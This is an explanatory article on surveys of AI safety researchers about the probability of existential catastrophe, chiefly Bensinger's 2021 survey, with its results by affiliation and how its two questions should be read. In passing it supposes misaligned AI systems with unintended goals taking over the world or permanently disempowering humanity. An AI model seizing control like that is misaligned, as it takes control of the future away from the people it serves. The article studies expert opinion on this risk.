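# Surveys of AI safety researchers on the probability of existential catastrophe

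## Who was surveyed, and what does a probability of existential catastrophe mean?

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence could do serious harm and how to prevent it. Many people in the field think advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly human extinction or some other loss from which humanity's prospects would never recover. A few surveys have asked them how likely that is. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed researchers in August 2020 and reported the results in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in California, ran a two-question survey in May 2021. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees a question of their own. The three results are easy to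 misread because each survey reached different people and described a different event, and because nobody can measure such a probability the way one measures a machine's failure rate.

### The safety community

No professional body keeps a register of AI safety researchers, so whoever runs a survey has to decide who counts. Clarke and his co-organisers wrote to 135 people. Some worked at university centres, such as the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Others worked at nonprofits such as MIRI and AI Impacts, at policy organisations such as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, or at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of the field. The rest were independent researchers. Bensinger covered fewer organisations but added safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, two companies that build AI.

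Technical safety researchers look for ways to make highly capable AI systems reliably produce beneficial outcomes. Governance researchers study the laws, company policies and international agreements that might control such systems. Funders decide which of these projects go ahead.

One reason to survey safety researchers separately is that they read and write arguments about catastrophe as part of their job, whereas most machine learning researchers have never specialised in the subject, though they are far more numerous and know at first hand how the systems work. Clarke and colleagues also had a more practical reason, which was to find out which accounts of how AI might destroy humanity's future the specialists believed. This was no longer clear by 2020, because the original accounts had drawn criticism and the newer ones were mostly blog posts, with neither the detail of a book nor the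 rigour of peer review. An answer would help researchers decide what to examine next, and since the views of leading researchers influence everyone else in the field, it seemed worth recording the full range of them.

Pooling different kinds of experts can also hide a real disagreement. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten (2021), in a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012–2014, philosophers of AI and people in similarly speculative fields put the probability of existential catastrophe at around 20%, while people in ordinary technical research put it at around 7%. Those figures are rounded and second-hand, but they differ by a factor of nearly three, which is too much for a single average to represent both groups well.

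Surveys of AI safety researchers mostly sample people who were worried about AI before they joined the field, since someone who thinks AI poses little danger has little reason to take a job preventing that danger. The results therefore reflect the beliefs of specialists in the risk, which may differ considerably from what a neutral panel would conclude.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

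The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012), he calls a risk existential if it threatens either to bring intelligent life from Earth to an early end or to destroy, permanently and drastically, that life's chances of developing in a desirable way. An existential catastrophe occurs when either of these happens.

The second half of the definition covers three kinds of outcome. Humanity might survive but never come near the level of technology it could have reached. It might reach that level in a form so irreversibly flawed that only a small part of the possible value ever comes about; one of Bostrom's examples is a rich civilisation of machines that have no conscious experience. Or it might start well and ruin its prospects later. Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that began on Earth, whatever its species,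 so humanity would not count as extinct if its descendants had changed beyond recognition.

The survey questions cover different parts of this idea, and the same expectations about the future can produce very different answers. Suppose that by 2090 AI systems run every government, army and company, and nobody will ever be able to overrule them, but eight billion people live on in comfort. Extinction has not occurred, but disempowerment has, because people have permanently lost control over the future. Whether the future is also drastically less valuable than it could have been depends on what the systems do with their power. It is if they spend the resources of the solar system on something worthless, but arguably not if they build a civilisation that people would have chosen for themselves on reflection. A respondent who was certain of this scenario should therefore answer 0% to a question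 about extinction, 100% to a question about disempowerment, and almost anything to a question about lost value.

An existential catastrophe can also happen while humans remain in control. If a human dictator commanded the same systems and was followed by successors who ruled badly forever, most of the future's value would be lost.

Bostrom concedes that the concept is partly a matter of values. One can describe extinction or stagnation in purely factual terms, but calling a future dismally flawed is a value judgment. Two people with identical forecasts may therefore give different probabilities because they disagree about what is valuable. "Drastically" is also vague, since one reader may take it to mean the loss of a tenth of the future's value and another nine tenths.

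Whatever a person's values, some probabilities can't consistently be higher than others. Nobody can consistently think extinction is more likely than "extinction or disempowerment", a catastrophe before 2100 more likely than one at any time, or a catastrophe from AI more likely than one from any cause. These constraints apply only to one person's answers. The answers of two different groups can easily violate them, which shows that the groups' views differ as well as the questions they were asked.

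### A degree of belief

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) distinguishes two notions of probability. A frequentist probability is based on how often something has happened, as when an insurer estimates the risk of a house fire from counts of past fires. A Bayesian probability expresses how strongly someone believes that something will happen, and it changes as evidence comes in. The frequentist notion is of little use for existential catastrophe. *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, a paper from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, points out that the most severe catastrophes have never happened, so data on past events cannot supply their probability. Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed 66 sources that put numbers on existential hazards, and every one that dealt with AI relied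 at least partly on somebody's opinion.

A respondent who answers 20% is reporting her belief that a catastrophe is about as likely as drawing the one black ball from a bag of five. That belief is still worth knowing. Bostrom compares the situation to a cave that may contain a hungry lion. Even if the cave is empty, a person who cannot tell has good reason to treat it as dangerous. Bostrom's own standard for the probability is the confidence that an ideally reasonable observer would have, given the evidence now available. Surveys collect the confidence of actual people, who may fall well short of that standard.

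The survey answers can't be checked the way weather forecasts can. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about twenty of them. Human extinction can happen only once, so there is no similar set of outcomes to compare the answers with. Beard and colleagues considered giving more weight to experts with a good record of predicting nearer events, but found no obvious way to tell how skill at short-term prediction relates to skill at long-term prediction.

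One reason people give figures as high as 5% or 10% for something that has never happened is that an argument for safety can itself be wrong. Bostrom also gives this explanation. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of some disaster at one in a million, but you think there is a 1% chance that the analysis contains a fatal error and a 10% chance of disaster if it does. Your overall probability is then about 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, and nearly all of it comes from doubt about the analysis.

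### Reading the results

A survey's sample frame is the list of people or organisations the organisers send it to. The response rate is the share of them who answer, which was 56% (75 of 135) in the 2020 survey. If the people who answer hold different views from those who do not, the result has non-response bias. A low response rate leaves more room for this bias, but does not show whether it exists or in which direction it shifts the result.

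Survey organisers generally report a median, a mean or both. If five people answer 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the median is the middle answer, 10%. The mean is the sum divided by five, 25.4%, which is higher than four of the five answers. If the highest answer were 30% instead of 90%, the mean would drop to 13.4% and the median would still be 10%. Answers about catastrophe often follow this pattern, with many low figures and a few very high ones, so the mean is usually higher than the median. Both are valid summaries, but only the mean depends on how high the highest answers are. The interquartile range, which holds the middle half of the answers, shows how much people disagree. In the first example it runs from 5% to 20%.

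A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another has happened. For a single person, the chance that superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human) arrives and causes extinction equals the chance that it arrives multiplied by the chance of extinction given that it arrives. Beard and colleagues warn that this arithmetic can fail for the medians of a group, and three people are enough to show it:

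| Person | AI arrives | Extinction, if it arrives | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| B | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Median | 50% | 50% | 9% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 25%, but the median person's estimate is 9%. Anyone who calculates an overall risk from published medians can make this mistake without noticing.

### The 2008 Oxford poll

The earliest forerunner of the later surveys was an informal questionnaire given to participants at a conference that the Future of Humanity Institute hosted in Oxford on 17–20 July 2008. The Oxford Martin School's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) describes a programme that covered nuclear terrorism, pandemics, nanotechnology, asteroids and the long-term fate of the universe. For each of eight causes, participants gave their best guess at the chance, before 2100, of at least a million deaths, at least a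 billion deaths, and human extinction.

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported a median estimate of 5% for the probability of extinction by superintelligent AI. Only weapons built with molecular nanotechnology, which assembles machinery molecule by molecule, had a median as high. The median was 2% for engineered pandemics, 1% for nuclear war, and 19% for extinction from all causes. The medians for nuclear war fell from 30% for a million deaths to 10% for a billion and 1% for extinction. But the median for AI was 10% for a million deaths and 5% for both a billion deaths and extinction, perhaps because participants thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone.

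The 5% estimate deserves little weight. Sandberg and Bostrom do not state how many people answered, so readers cannot calculate a response rate. They dropped blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, in which case the medians are too high. They also warned of unpacking bias, the tendency to judge a risk as larger when it is split into named parts, and of the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge an event as likely because examples come easily to mind. Beard and colleagues add that people who fill in a questionnaire at a conference may influence one another, which weakens the main reason for averaging their opinions. Bostrom later described the survey as an informal poll of mainly academic experts who did not necessarily represent the wider expert community.

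The question covered only deaths, so it excluded a future in which people lived on under the permanent control of machines. Participants also were not asked how likely superintelligent AI was to arrive before 2100. Someone who thought it certain to arrive and 5% likely to be fatal would therefore have given the same answer as someone who thought it 10% likely to arrive and 50% likely to be fatal if it did.

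### How the surveys were designed

The three later surveys covered people much closer to AI, but each had a question about a different event. The Summit question does not mention AI.

| Date | Organiser | Sample frame | Respondents | Response rate | Event | Time limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2008 | Sandberg and Bostrom | Participants in the Oxford conference | Not stated | Not known | At least a million deaths, at least a billion deaths, or extinction, from each of eight causes; extinction overall | Before 2100 |
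| August 2020 | Clarke and colleagues | 135 researchers at safety and governance organisations, or working independently | 75 | 56% | Existential catastrophe due to AI; also the probability of particular scenarios, given such a catastrophe | None in the main question; 50 years in another |
| May 2021 | Rob Bensinger | About 117 people working on long-term AI topics at or around MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university centres | 44 | About 38% | Future drastically less valuable than it could have been, because of too little technical safety research (Question 1) or because AI systems do not do what their deployers intended (Question 2) | None |
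| February 2026 | Organisers of the Summit on Existential Security | Summit attendees | 59 who agreed to publication | Not known | Human extinction or permanent human disempowerment, from any cause | Before 2100 |

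## What did the 2021 survey of researchers at safety organisations find?

Bensinger ran the 2021 survey partly to check a prediction he had made about the views of AI safety researchers. In April 2021 Joe Carlsmith published his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* as part of a research project at Open Philanthropy. He put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from power-seeking AI systems at about 5%. Bensinger objected in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thought that people there tended to publish low estimates, and he repeated a prediction from 2017 to show how far these were from what specialists believed. He had predicted that at least 80% of the AI safety researchers at five organisations would give a probability above 10% that researchers would fail to solve some technical safety problem and that the future would permanently lose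 a drastic part of its value as a result. The five were MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI).

In 2017 Bensinger had criticised 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, which put the risk of a severe catastrophe from machine intelligence within 100 years at between 1% and 10%. If his prediction was right, most specialists' estimates fell outside that range. Carlsmith replied that, except at MIRI, the prediction did not fit what he had heard from the specialists he consulted, and that he would like to see more public data. Another commenter asked Bensinger whether he would bet on his prediction. Clarke and colleagues had collected their answers but not yet published them, so there was little evidence to settle the question. Bensinger sent out his own survey on 3 May.

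### Who received the survey

Bensinger's *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021) reports that he sent the survey directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI, most of whom Beth Barnes of OpenAI had suggested. He also asked one representative each at OpenAI, FHI, DeepMind, CHAI and Open Philanthropy to forward it to everyone who researched long-term AI topics or had done a lot of such work in the past.

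He had first planned to ask a single question, and only of technical safety researchers at the five organisations in his prediction. Rohin Shah, a researcher who commented on his drafts, suggested adding Open Philanthropy and including people who worked on strategy and forecasting. Carl Shulman, a researcher who also commented, proposed a second question.

The survey closed on 26 May with 44 responses from about 117 recipients, a response rate of about 38%. Some people did not receive it until 17 May, but the delay seems to have made little difference. Excluding respondents who did not name an affiliation, Bensinger put the response rate at about 30% for people who received it on 3 or 4 May and about 28% for those who received it between 15 and 17 May.

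The figure of 117 is approximate because three of the representatives could not give an exact count. The CHAI representative gave a number from memory that might have been off by one or two. The FHI representative sent the survey to a fairly large group and thought that five to eight of its members might not qualify. At OpenAI, Barnes posted the survey in a chat channel with 85 members, told them to reply only if they fitted Bensinger's description, and guessed how many fitted it. Removing eight people at FHI would raise the response rate only to about 40%. The guess about OpenAI could affect the rate more, since it was one person's impression of a large channel.

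Respondents could tick one box if they had done a lot of technical safety research and another if they had done a lot of governance research or strategy analysis. In the anonymised answers that Bensinger released, 26 people ticked only the technical box, ten ticked only the strategy box, two ticked both and six ticked neither. The six who ticked neither, including three of the ten respondents from FHI, had still received the survey as people with a past or present interest in the subject.

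Naming an affiliation was optional, and 17 respondents did not give one. None of the others named DeepMind, so its researchers either did not respond or are among those 17. The survey therefore provides no usable evidence about what people at DeepMind thought.

### What the questions meant

Both questions were about a drastic loss of the future's value. In Question 1 the cause was too little technical safety research, and in Question 2 it was AI systems not doing what their deployers intended. Neither question was conditional on anyone building highly capable AI.

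A note explained that Question 1 called for a comparison with a world that was otherwise as similar as possible but had put a huge effort into technical safety research. Before releasing the results, Bensinger posted the questions online for others to try. On the discussion site LessWrong, one reader of *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey* wrote that the note had completely changed their interpretation. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum raised their answer from 2.5% to 4% after reading the note. These readers may not have been respondents, but a respondent who skipped the note could have answered a noticeably different question.

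The word "drastically" was also unclear to some people. One respondent, who answered 20% to both questions, could not tell whether it covered a future far better than the present but still short of what was possible, or only something like the destruction of the world, and tried to give an answer between the two. After the results came out, another reader asked how large the loss had to be. Bensinger answered that losing one galaxy would not be an existential catastrophe, because it is such a small part of what humanity could reach, but that losing a tenth of all reachable galaxies would be. He agreed that an explicit threshold would probably have been better.

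### The overall results

One respondent gave ranges instead of single figures, 10–50% for Question 1 and 10–90% for Question 2. The results below are for the other 43.

| | Question 1: too little technical research | Question 2: AI not doing what its deployers intended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 30% | 40% |
| Median | 20% | 30% |
| Interquartile range | 10–50% | 15–63% |
| Lowest answer | 1.9% | 2% |
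| Highest answer | 98% | 98% |
| Answers of 10% or less | 16 | 9 |
| Answers of 50% or more | 11 | 18 |

Most respondents gave a higher probability for Question 2 than for Question 1, generally because they doubted that technical research alone would be enough. The median for Question 2 was 30%, which is high for an event of this kind, but the answers varied widely. Eighteen people saw at least a 50% chance that the future would lose most, or at least a drastic part, of its potential in this way, while nine put the chance at 10% or less. They disagreed this much even though they worked on the same problem, often in the same building, and had presumably read much the same arguments.

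The lowest pair of answers, 1.9% and 2%, came from a technical researcher at OpenAI. This respondent put the probability that humans would achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, at about 94%, and so must have expected it to go well in nearly every case. At the other end, one person at MIRI answered 96% and 98%, and another answered 98% and 96%.

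Many respondents warned that their figures were unstable. One, who answered 68% and 63%, wrote that a few more hours of thought or a change of mood could easily move either number by tens of percentage points. Another had spent about three minutes on the survey, though he or she had already spent many days on related questions. The person who gave ranges explained that his or her opinion tended to vary within them. There was at least one exception, a technical researcher at OpenAI who had been thinking about the same questions for years and whose numbers had hardly changed in the last two.

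This instability is a reason to ignore small differences between answers, such as 63% and 68%, but it doesn't explain the overall spread. If all 43 people held roughly the same view and reported it with a lot of noise, the answers from each organisation would be about as scattered as those from the whole group, but the answers from MIRI and OpenAI are not.

Bensinger also noticed that people who gave high probabilities tended to leave more substantive comments, but did not know why. Anyone who reads only the comments will therefore overestimate how pessimistic the group was.

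### Technical and strategy researchers

Bensinger plotted each response as a point, with Question 1 on the horizontal axis and Question 2 on the vertical, and drew separate charts for technical and strategy researchers. The technical researchers' points are scattered along the diagonal, from near 0% on both questions to near 100% on both. The strategy researchers' points are mostly on the left, since nine of the ten answered 20% or less to Question 1. Six of these nine also answered 18% or less to Question 2, while the other three answered 50%. The tenth strategy researcher answered 80% to Question 1 and 95% to Question 2.

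Among the 26 people who ticked only the technical box, the median answer was about 23% for Question 1 and 35% for Question 2, compared with 12% and about 17% among the ten who ticked only the strategy box. Part of the difference comes from respondents who named MIRI, who made up four of the 26 and none of the ten. Without those four, the technical medians fall to 20% and 30%, still above the strategy-only medians.

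The strategy group had only ten people, so its median is weak evidence. Different answers from two or three of them would have moved it a long way, and three of the ten answered 50% to Question 2. The difference in spread on Question 1 is somewhat better supported, since eight of the 26 technical researchers answered 50% or more and only one strategy researcher did.

### Results by affiliation

The answers differ most between MIRI staff and everyone else who named an employer. Bensinger posted most of the means and several of the medians below in reply to readers' comments, and the other figures can be calculated from the published answers.

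| Affiliation named | People | Question 1, mean | Question 2, mean | Question 2, median | Question 2, range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI | 5 | 70% | 80% | 70% | 66–98% |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 39% | 39% | 39% | 15–63% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 16% | 35% | 43% | 6–50% |
| FHI | 10 | 19% | 27% | 15% | 10–56% |
| OpenAI | 6 | 13% | 21% | 26% | 2–30% |
| All named affiliations except MIRI | 22 | 19% | 28% | 26% | 2–63% |
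| None | 16 | 33% | 45% | 35% | 3–95% |

All five respondents at MIRI gave a higher probability on Question 2 than any of the 22 who named another organisation. The lowest answer from MIRI was 66%, and the highest from the others was 63%. This lack of overlap is remarkable, given that these researchers read one another's work and sometimes collaborate. OpenAI was at the other extreme, with no answer above 30%.

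Several of the other averages are not close to any individual answer. The CHAI mean of 39% comes from two people, who answered 15% and 63%. At FHI, six people answered between 10% and 15% and four between 40% and 56%, giving a mean of 27%. FHI's mean was higher than OpenAI's, but its median was lower.

None of these figures can be taken as an organisation's view. The survey went to 17 people at MIRI, and the 80% figure comes from only five of them. The other twelve either did not answer or did not name their employer. Respondents who did not state an affiliation gave higher answers on average than the non-MIRI groups, ranging from 3% to 95%. They could include more people from MIRI, people who had left OpenAI, or people from DeepMind.

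Excluding the five respondents who named MIRI lowers the mean for Question 2 from 40% to 35% and leaves the median at 30%. For Question 1, it lowers the mean from 30% to 25% and the median from 20% to 15%. The typical remaining respondent still saw a substantial chance of catastrophe. MIRI's share of respondents matters more when comparing these results with the 2020 survey, in which only one person named MIRI.

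### Was Bensinger's prediction right?

In the 2021 survey, 19 respondents named one of the five organisations and had done technical or strategy research. Of these, 11 (58%) gave Question 1 a probability above 10%, as did 10 (67%) of the 15 who had done technical research. Bensinger called the 58% figure "a far cry" from the 80% he had predicted. He thought that views in the field had probably shifted since 2017, but also that the result cast some doubt on his original claim, and that he should have hedged more when he repeated it.

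He may have conceded slightly too much. Of the eight people who fell short of the threshold, five had answered exactly 10%. If he had written "at least 10%" in 2017 instead of "more than 10%", 16 of the 19 (84%) would have met the threshold and his prediction would have come true. An unsure person would probably choose a round number like 10% for a risk that seems serious but not likely, so setting the threshold there made the prediction a poor test.

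However, the prediction depended heavily on MIRI's five respondents, all of whom gave estimates above 10%. Only six of the 14 respondents from other organisations (43%) did so. Carlsmith's doubt was about people outside MIRI, and their responses support it.

Question 1 also differs a little from the claim in the prediction. Someone who believes that a certain technical problem has no solution, and that this will ruin the future, should accept that researchers will fail to solve it but give a low answer to Question 1, because more research would not have helped. Some researchers may therefore have agreed with the claim more strongly than their answers suggest. Nobody ran such a survey in 2017, so there is no way to tell whether the prediction was true when he made it.

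Twenty-seven of the 43 respondents gave Question 1 a probability above 10%, the top of the 80,000 Hours range that Bensinger had objected to. That is a clear majority, but well short of four in five. The comparison is loose because 80,000 Hours made its estimate four years earlier and for a 100-year period, while the survey had no time limit.

### What readers expected

On 28 May, four days before releasing the results, Bensinger published the questions and methods in *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey* and invited readers to guess the answers. He would have preferred readers to sketch the whole distribution of answers, but at their request he added a forecasting tool where they could enter a mean and a median for each question.

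Most forecasters guessed too low, especially on Question 1. A comment under the results lists the entries of six forecasters, though the tool stayed open after publication, so they could have seen the results first. For the median on Question 1 they guessed 5%, 6%, 10%, 15%, 15% and 64%, and the result was 20%. Five of them also forecast the median on Question 2, guessing 5%, 17%, 25%, 30% and 37%, and the result was 30%. The complete forecast with the smallest total error was still too low on all four figures, with means of 23% and 33% and medians of 15% and 25%. The guess of 5% for both medians came from Sam Clarke, who had helped run the 2020 survey and was about to publish its results.

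A reader who posted as MichaelA forecast a mean of 14% for Question 1, but the actual mean was 30%. He expected a mean of about 40% from people at MIRI and about 7% from everyone else, and thought that MIRI would supply roughly a quarter of the respondents. The actual means were 70% for MIRI and about 19% for those who named another organisation. MIRI's share of the people who named an affiliation was 19%, so he overestimated its share, but his forecast was still too low because he underestimated the means of both groups.

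Another reader forecast the mean for each organisation:

| Affiliation | Question 1, forecast | Question 1, result | Question 2, forecast | Question 2, result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI | 50% | 70% | 60% | 80% |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 15% | 39% | 18% | 39% |
| Open Philanthropy | 6% | 16% | 8% | 35% |
| FHI | 7% | 19% | 11% | 27% |
| OpenAI | 11% | 13% | 15% | 21% |
| DeepMind | 6% | No respondents | 8% | No respondents |

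All ten forecasts that could be checked against a survey result were too low, and the one for Open Philanthropy on Question 2 was too low by a factor of more than four. The reader correctly predicted that MIRI would rank highest, and attributed the errors to being relatively optimistic about the risk.

When MichaelA added the survey to his database of published estimates of existential risk, its result was roughly the fourth highest of about 15. This surprised him, because most of the earlier estimates came from people at the same organisations. Bensinger suspected that optimists had been readier to publish numbers. He argued that someone who calls a risk improbable but worth attention sounds like a sober scientist, while someone who calls it probable sounds like a crank, and that pessimists might also fear setting off a panic. If he was right, readers who judged the field's views by its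 published estimates would have guessed too low.

One commenter's experience lends this some support. He had noticed himself giving lower figures when talking to people he thought high ones would put off. MichaelA was not convinced. He pointed out that if the pressure of speaking in public were the cause, earlier anonymous surveys should also have produced high figures, and they had not. The objection is good, although two of the three surveys he had in mind, the Oxford poll of 2008 and a survey of machine learning researchers, had reached quite different people. The third, the 2020 survey, had gone to several of the same organisations nine months earlier.

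## How much of the risk did respondents attribute to too little technical research?

The median answers were 20% for Question 1 and 30% for Question 2. Many catastrophes count under both questions and some count under neither, so these medians don't show that respondents attributed two thirds of the risk to too little technical research.

### What the questions compare

Question 1 compares our future with that of a similar world that makes a huge effort in technical safety research. As an example, Bensinger asked respondents to imagine that whole-brain emulation, which runs copies of human minds as software, lets ten thousand top researchers work together for what feels to them like 200 years, well before anyone builds AGI. Respondents were to assume that the technology changes nothing else about the world.

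Suppose a company deploys an AI system with goals that nobody intended, and the system takes over the world. The takeover counts under Question 1 only if the ten thousand researchers would have found a way to prevent it and the company would have used it. Bensinger added that he did not mean a comparison with a world in which God hands humanity a perfect program. More catastrophes would count under that comparison, because a perfect program might avoid problems that no amount of research could solve.

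Question 1 therefore covers any catastrophe that enough technical research would have prevented, even if the lack of research was not the main cause. In a comment on *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey*, MichaelA said he first thought Question 1 was about the main cause, and raised his answer after reading the note.

Question 2 covers any loss that results from AI systems not doing what their deployers intended, whether or not anyone could have prevented it. Bensinger included both questions because a respondent might expect serious misalignment even in the world with the huge research effort, and so give a lower answer to Question 1.

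Question 2 does not cover "all other failures". The two questions sort catastrophes in two different ways:

| | The huge research effort would have prevented it | The huge research effort would not have prevented it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI systems did not do what their deployers intended | Counts under both questions | Counts under Question 2 only |
| The catastrophe had another cause | Counts under Question 1 only | Counts under neither |

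A dictator who uses perfectly obedient AI to rule forever belongs in the bottom row. One respondent at FHI worried about another scenario that belongs there, in which AI speeds up science until somebody invents a drug that makes people happy whatever they are doing. Everyone takes it and is content to live like monks, even though the AI systems may have done exactly what their deployers wanted.

### What a pair of answers implies

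Call the event in Question 1 *A* and the event in Question 2 *B*. Each probability is the sum of two parts:

P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A without B)

P(B) = P(A and B) + P(B without A)

Subtracting the first line from the second removes the shared part:

P(B) − P(A) = P(B without A) − P(A without B)

The gap between a respondent's two answers therefore shows only the difference between the probability of *A* without *B* and the probability of *B* without *A*, not either probability itself. Someone who answers 50% to both questions may think that *A* and *B* are the same event, or that exactly one of them will happen and each is equally likely.

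The answers do limit how much *A* and *B* can overlap, however. For the respondent at Open Philanthropy who answered 20% and 50%, the probability of both *A* and *B* can't be more than 20%, because *A* itself has a probability of only 20%. At least 30 of the 50 percentage points for *B* must therefore lie outside *A*. The probability of at least one of the two events is 20% + 50% minus the overlap, so it lies between 50% and 70%. It reaches 70% only if there is no overlap, which would mean that even the huge effort could never prevent a misalignment catastrophe, and hardly anyone who works on AI safety believes that.

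If two answers add up to more than 100%, they must overlap by at least the amount above 100%. The table shows these limits for six respondents.

| Answers to Questions 1 and 2 | Both events | Question 2 only | Question 1 only | At least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20%, 50% | 0–20% | 30–50% | 0–20% | 50–70% |
| 26%, 66% | 0–26% | 40–66% | 0–26% | 66–92% |
| 20%, 90% | 10–20% | 70–80% | 0–10% | 90–100% |
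| 50%, 50% | 0–50% | 0–50% | 0–50% | 50–100% |
| 73%, 70% | 43–70% | 0–27% | 3–30% | 73–100% |
| 10%, 5% | 0–5% | 0–5% | 5–10% | 10–15% |

Even the last column is not the respondent's total risk from AI, because it leaves out catastrophes that count under neither question.

### Why the medians cannot be subtracted

The median answer to Question 2 was 10 percentage points higher than the median answer to Question 1, but this doesn't show how much any one person's answers differed, because the two medians may come from different people. Suppose three people answer Questions 1 and 2 with (10%, 50%), (20%, 20%) and (50%, 30%). The medians are 20% and 30%, as in the survey, but the individual differences are +40, 0 and −20 points.

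Of the 43 people who gave single figures, 29 gave a higher answer to Question 2, nine gave the same answer to both questions, and five gave a higher answer to Question 1. The median gap was 5 points, half the 10-point difference between the medians. Two people put Question 2 exactly 10 points higher.

The mean answer was about 30% for Question 1 and 40% for Question 2, so the average gap was about 10 points. Most of that gap came from six respondents whose answers to Question 2 were at least 25 points higher. If those six had given the same answer to both questions, the average gap would have been about 4 points. The typical respondent saw little difference between the questions, and twenty-five gave two answers within 5 points of each other.

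### Why some people gave Question 2 a higher answer

The most common explanation was that people might not use the solutions that researchers find. A strategy researcher at FHI who answered 10% and 12% explained the small gap by saying that whoever builds AGI might not follow the research. A technical researcher at MIRI who answered 26% and 66% listed this possibility and two others. Alignment might be impossible, or aligned systems (systems that do what people intend) might always be less capable than misaligned ones, in which case competition would push developers towards the dangerous kind.

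A respondent at Open Philanthropy, who answered 15% and 50%, described how human preferences could make the problem impossible to solve. Those preferences may be so incoherent, and depend so much on the order in which people think things through, that an AI could satisfy them only after shaping them into something arbitrary. In this scenario, people who had reflected slightly differently would dislike the resulting world, and more technical research would not change this. The respondent counted such a future under Question 2 but doubted that it was a typical case of a drastic loss.

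Some gaps depended on what respondents counted as technical research. The respondent who answered 20% and 50% thought that work on deployment was very important and assumed Question 1 excluded it. The respondent with the largest gap in the survey, who answered 20% and 90%, thought that avoiding catastrophe required major efforts of many kinds, and that enough technical research was necessary but not sufficient.

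That last answer shows how poorly Question 1 divides blame when several things go wrong at once. If a good outcome requires both technical research and an international agreement, and the world has neither, adding only one would not prevent the catastrophe. The catastrophe would therefore not count under Question 1 or under a similar question about too little diplomacy. But if either research or diplomacy alone would have been enough, the catastrophe would count in full under both questions. The answers to a set of such questions can therefore add up to much less or much more than the total risk.

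### Why five people gave Question 1 a higher answer

All five people who gave a higher probability for Question 1 than for Question 2 had done a lot of technical safety research. One of them, who answered 10% and 5%, reasoned that a massive research effort might also fix coordination failures, even if researchers could only do so through technical work on AI. Question 1 would then include some risk from nuclear war, climate change and authoritarian government. The respondent found it hard to estimate the probability of so many things and thought the 5% was much better grounded than the 10%.

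Another respondent, who answered 73% and 70%, gave some weight to AI problems that have technical solutions but are not misalignment. A third, at MIRI, answered 98% and 96%. The difference came from a remote possibility that people would deliberately salvage a small part of the future's value. In that case, the AI would have done what they intended, but full alignment would have achieved far more.

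The other two mainly commented on how to interpret the questions. The person who answered 80% and 70% wrote that much depended on whether Question 2 meant what deployers want now or what they would want after reflection. The person who answered 68% and 63% was unsure whether Question 1 covered failures to apply research, but decided to include cases in which some people do enough research and others do not know about it, do not care or apply it badly.

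### How much the wording changed the answers

A technical researcher at OpenAI made the opposite choice about unused research. They imagined ten thousand researchers working for 200 years and then handing a blueprint to the people building AGI, who might or might not follow it, and answered 15% to Question 1 and 30% to Question 2. If the researchers built the first system themselves, the two answers would be about the same. The gap therefore came from whether the builders would follow the research, which the survey did not specify.

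Three other respondents said how much their answer to Question 2 would change under a different reading. One, a strategy researcher at FHI, answered 10% and 50% but worried that Question 2 could be vacuously true. A nearly ideal future may require advanced AI that does what people want. If nobody ever builds such AI, the future falls far short, in a sense because AI systems are not doing what people wanted, but really because they are not capable enough. On the narrow reading the respondent found most plausible, which excludes such cases, the answer fell from 50% to about 15%.

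A technical researcher at FHI had a different objection, that deployers may want things that are bad for the future, in which case it could be better if their systems disobeyed. This person took Question 2 to mean systems doing things that are systematically bad for the future's overall value and answered 56%, but would have answered 38% to the literal question. The person at MIRI who answered 98% and 96% expected many deployers not to care what happened, but assumed that even they did not intend to die at once. This person's answer to Question 2 would drop to about 85% if such deaths did not count as unintended.

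| Answers given | Answer that would change | New answer | Gap as given | Gap under the other reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15%, 30% | Question 1 | About 30% | +15 points | About 0 |
| 10%, 50% | Question 2 | About 15% | +40 points | About +5 points |
| 48%, 56% | Question 2 | 38% | +8 points | −10 points |
| 98%, 96% | Question 2 | About 85% | −2 points | About −13 points |

These four people had thought about the wording more than most, so their answers may be unusually sensitive to it. But every change was larger than the survey's median gap of 5 points, and one gap changed direction. A small gap in this survey is therefore weak evidence of what a respondent believed about technical research.

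Two readers interpreted the high answers differently, and neither could check their interpretation. One wondered whether some respondents had misread the questions as conditional and given the probability of a drastic loss assuming that research was insufficient, or that AI was misaligned, instead of the probability that both the failure and the loss would occur. The other knew at least one person in the field who held views that extreme, and expected that the people who gave high answers meant them.

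### Can the research effort grow while everything else stays the same?

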